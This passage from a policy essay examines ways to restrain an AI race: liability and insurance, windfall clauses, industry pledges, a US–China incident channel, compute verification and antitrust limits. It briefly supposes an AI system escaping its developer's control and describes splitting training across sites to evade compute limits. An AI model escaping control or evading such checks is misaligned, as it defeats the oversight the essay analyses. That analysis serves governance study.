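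### Harm too large to pay for

Liability would make developers pay for damage without anyone voting on their plans. In a passage Zvi quotes, Amodei says AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI safety laws. He also thinks liability isn't enough without regulation, and Zvi agrees. Since October, a White House task force has been considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

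The main weakness is that a company can't lose more than it owns. For example, a developer worth 100 each year has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident that costs 2. A safeguard costing 3 a year would prevent both. Without it, the expected harm is 10.2 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the developer can pay only 100 after a disaster, so its own expected bill is 1.2 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend 3.

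| Rule | Developer's expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | 1.2 | No |
| Ordinary damages, plus compulsory insurance of 500 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Ordinary damages, plus a penalty of 90 for each small accident | 10.2 | Yes |

The developer's incentive is weaker still if the disaster could destroy the courts or kill the people who would have sued. In that case, the developer expects to pay only for small accidents, which comes to 0.2 a year in the example. A government running its own AI project might also be immune from lawsuits, as a government using SAI might be.

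In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in which courts would hold developers strictly liable for some AI harms and award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. In the example, a penalty of 90 on top of the ordinary damages makes the developer face the full expected harm while it can still pay.

The July breach shows how this might work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called the economic damage minimal but warned that a more capable swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses within 6 to 12 months. Ordinary damages would reflect only the small loss, whereas Weil's penalty would also reflect the possible large one. But a court would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, and experts would disagree widely.

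Weil's approach also needs small accidents to happen first. If the small accident in the example had only a 1 per cent chance each year, the penalty would have to be 900, which the developer couldn't pay. Large penalties would also give developers more reason to hide small accidents. Courts would need mandatory incident reports, heavy penalties for concealment and someone inside the company who could check.

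### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that can tell whether a developer has good safeguards can charge careful developers less, so developers pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. At a fair price, the insurance of 500 in the table would cost a developer with no safeguard 5 a year. If the premium didn't depend on what the developer did, insurance would give it no reason to be careful.

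Insurers would struggle to price coverage for AI catastrophes because they have no records of past ones, as they do for house fires and car crashes. Many developers use similar methods, so one flaw could lead to claims against several of them at once. A private insurer can also go bankrupt, which would again leave damages unpaid.

The US nuclear industry offers a precedent. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes to a shared fund, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. But Congress capped their liability, and the insurance and fund together cover roughly $16 billion, far below the damage Amodei fears from AI. A similar cap for AI would leave developers with the weak incentive to prevent accidents that insurance was supposed to correct. The government could cover larger losses and charge developers for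 it in advance, although officials would have to estimate the same unknown risk.

### Sharing the winnings

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away a rising share of any extraordinarily large profits. Such profits might exceed 1 per cent of the world's annual output, or more than a trillion dollars. The promise costs a company almost nothing unless it earns such profits, so companies may find it easier to accept before anyone knows which of them will.

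A windfall clause could slow a race by making victory less valuable, though it doesn't pay for accidents. Suppose the winner of a race between two developers gets 100 and the loser nothing. Skipping a safety test raises a developer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5, but adds an expected loss of 3 from accidents, so the developer skips the test. If the winner had to give 20 to the loser and another 20 to the rest of the world, the difference between winning and losing would fall from 100 to 40. Skipping the test would then be worth only 2, less than the expected loss, and the developer would run it.

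Most of this effect comes from the money the loser gets. If the winner gave the whole 40 to the rest of the world instead, winning would still be worth 60 more than losing, and a competitor would gain exactly as much as it lost by skipping the test. A clause designed to share AI's benefits fairly with poor countries might therefore restrain competitors less than one that paid the runners-up.

Countries could make a similar bargain. Forethought's proposal to offer equity to non-members would in effect pay laggards not to build rival systems. The leader would be safe from being overtaken, which might be worth more to it than the equity. But a laggard could exaggerate its chances of catching up, or start a frontier programme mainly to be paid for stopping it. The leader's promise would also be hard to enforce, because a company or country with far better AI than anyone else might be too powerful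 for the others to make it pay. Laggards would therefore want their equity, and some control over the system, before they gave up their own programmes.

### What companies have promised

Formal schemes have been proposed but not implemented. Companies and governments have made smaller commitments since the summer of 2026, but most of these require little, as the table shows.

| Agreement | Who made it | What they agreed to | Who checks |
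|---|---|---|---|
| July letter on pacing AI | Senior employees of several AI companies | No limits of their own; they asked for government help with a global slowdown | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Ongoing access for outside evaluators, much like that of employees | Evaluators such as METR |
| White House Accord, September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal controls, audits and board reviews | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards |
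| US–China dialogue, September | The two governments | Talks on risks, and a channel for reporting incidents | Nobody |

The employees who signed the July letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. This fits the two-developer example, in which a company may want to pause only if its rival does. The letter couldn't assure any company that its rivals would pause, because the signatories didn't commit their employers to anything.

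Amodei's September essay went further, proposing three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

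Embedded evaluators address the difficulty of seeing incidents like the July breach from outside. They check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors answer to a public authority that can punish a bank, but evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Zvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

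In November Amodei suggested that the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. This suggests that a company may accept much more restraint if its competitors have to accept it too.

The White House Accord has more signatories but no limit on pace. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the single-page text commits signatories to monitor their models during training and use, keep an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an external auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

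According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has met these dates, which is an improvement on the original text. They can't easily tell whether an auditor is strict, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

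The Accord passes the participation test mainly because a company that already has internal controls and a board gives up almost nothing by signing. An agreement to delay a valuable model would be a much better test of whether companies will restrain themselves, but it would expose them to the antitrust laws.

### Washington and Beijing

An agreement among American companies would leave out China, the foreign country most able to compete with them. On 25 September the US government announced a channel with China for reporting incidents and regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue".

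Even if neither country trusted the other, one government could use a channel after an accident to warn that a system had escaped its developer's control, so that the other didn't mistake the damage for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had publicly stated who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

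After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments didn't put this in any written statement. The two countries had agreed in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Neither understanding covers how fast companies develop AI.

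China has reason to distrust broader limits. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, its delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". Amodei's plan would do little to reassure them, because he wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls. On 16 November the US government tightened those controls, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

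If a common limit on frontier AI fixed the present order, with the United States ahead and China short of chips, China might prefer to keep racing rather than join. The United States could offer access to some chips or a share of the gains in return for Chinese restraint. But those chips would make it easier for China to overtake the United States if China broke the deal, so the United States would want a reliable way to check how China used them.

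### Checking how companies use computing power

Governments can count some of what goes into training a model, although they can't measure its danger from a satellite. The total computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the calculations each can do per second, the share of that capacity used, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, working at 40 per cent of capacity, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days. They would pass a limit of 10²⁶ after 29 days.

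An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has can work out the largest training run it could have completed. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could require them to register each sale, and could then look for missing chips. Large data centres are also difficult to hide because they use so much electricity. Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a model or run one for customers. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights. Inspectors could then rerun small parts of the training to compare the snapshots with the developer's records.

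A country could try to evade a limit by dividing a run among many smaller sites. Ten data centres with 10,000 chips each could together do the same 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days, although none would pass the limit alone. Inspectors would need to know whether the sites were working together. Improved methods would also weaken any fixed limit. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer could achieve with 10²⁶ calculations what once took 8 × 10²⁶. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, perhaps by a vote like those in the ozone treaty.

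Counting chips is most useful for detecting whether someone has trained an unusually large model. It would have done little to prevent the July breach, which happened during a test. To monitor internal use, inspectors would have to see what the models were doing and what safeguards were in place. Companies are reluctant to show that much even to evaluators they invite, and a government would be even more reluctant to show it to a foreign rival. A treaty might therefore start with limits on large training runs and leave internal use to national regulators.

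### When agreeing to slow down is illegal

American companies that agreed with each other to slow down might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see a slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. If the court decided that this was the agreement's only purpose, the agreement would be illegal however good the safety reasons were. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Existing exemptions, such as one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

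An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend under antitrust law than a promise to slow down together. Lawyers disagree about how far that law reaches. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe can promote competition, while John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by describing their plan as a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views. It also reports that European regulators fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

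Paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged slowdown agreement. Scripps News reports that much of their case rests on public statements made on 12 September, when leaders of the other three companies supported the essay by Anthropic's Amodei. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. But public statements are one of the few ways companies can reassure one another without a formal deal, and they would become risky if courts treated them as an illegal agreement.

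Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. OpenAI has said it doesn't need one to start such discussions. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, current and former antitrust officials are also sceptical of a waiver, since the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. A 2014 government statement supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but it may not cover the agreements that would restrain a race most, which are those on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

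A law that set the pace for every company would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have called for AI legislation. Trump opposes such rules and could veto a bill.

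### Protecting incumbents and losing benefits

Critics of these proposals fear that safety rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Both have a point about who gains, because a company with an approved model could keep selling it while a new competitor waited for permission to offer something similar.

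An approval rule could limit this effect by covering only models more capable than those already approved. Smaller companies could then catch up without a vote, and the leaders would bear most of the delay. The leaders also shouldn't vote on their competitors' models. Expensive audits and insurance could still keep newcomers out, since a large company can spread the cost over far more customers. Forethought's plan goes furthest towards a monopoly because it bans all frontier training outside the project. Its supporters accept this in exchange for being able to slow down.

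China's objection is similar. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. An equal limit on both countries would still favour whichever was ahead when it took effect.

A veto could also delay large benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a long wait would harm people who are ill now. If a year's delay loses 10 units of benefit and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 percentage point. Someone who expects AI to bring ten times the benefits would require a reduction of more than 10 points.

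A delay lowers that chance only if developers use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that even an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Under Weitzman's rule, a quarter of the votes could keep a halt in place long after that work had stopped producing results. An assembly might therefore make each halt expire after a set period unless its supporters could show what more time would achieve.
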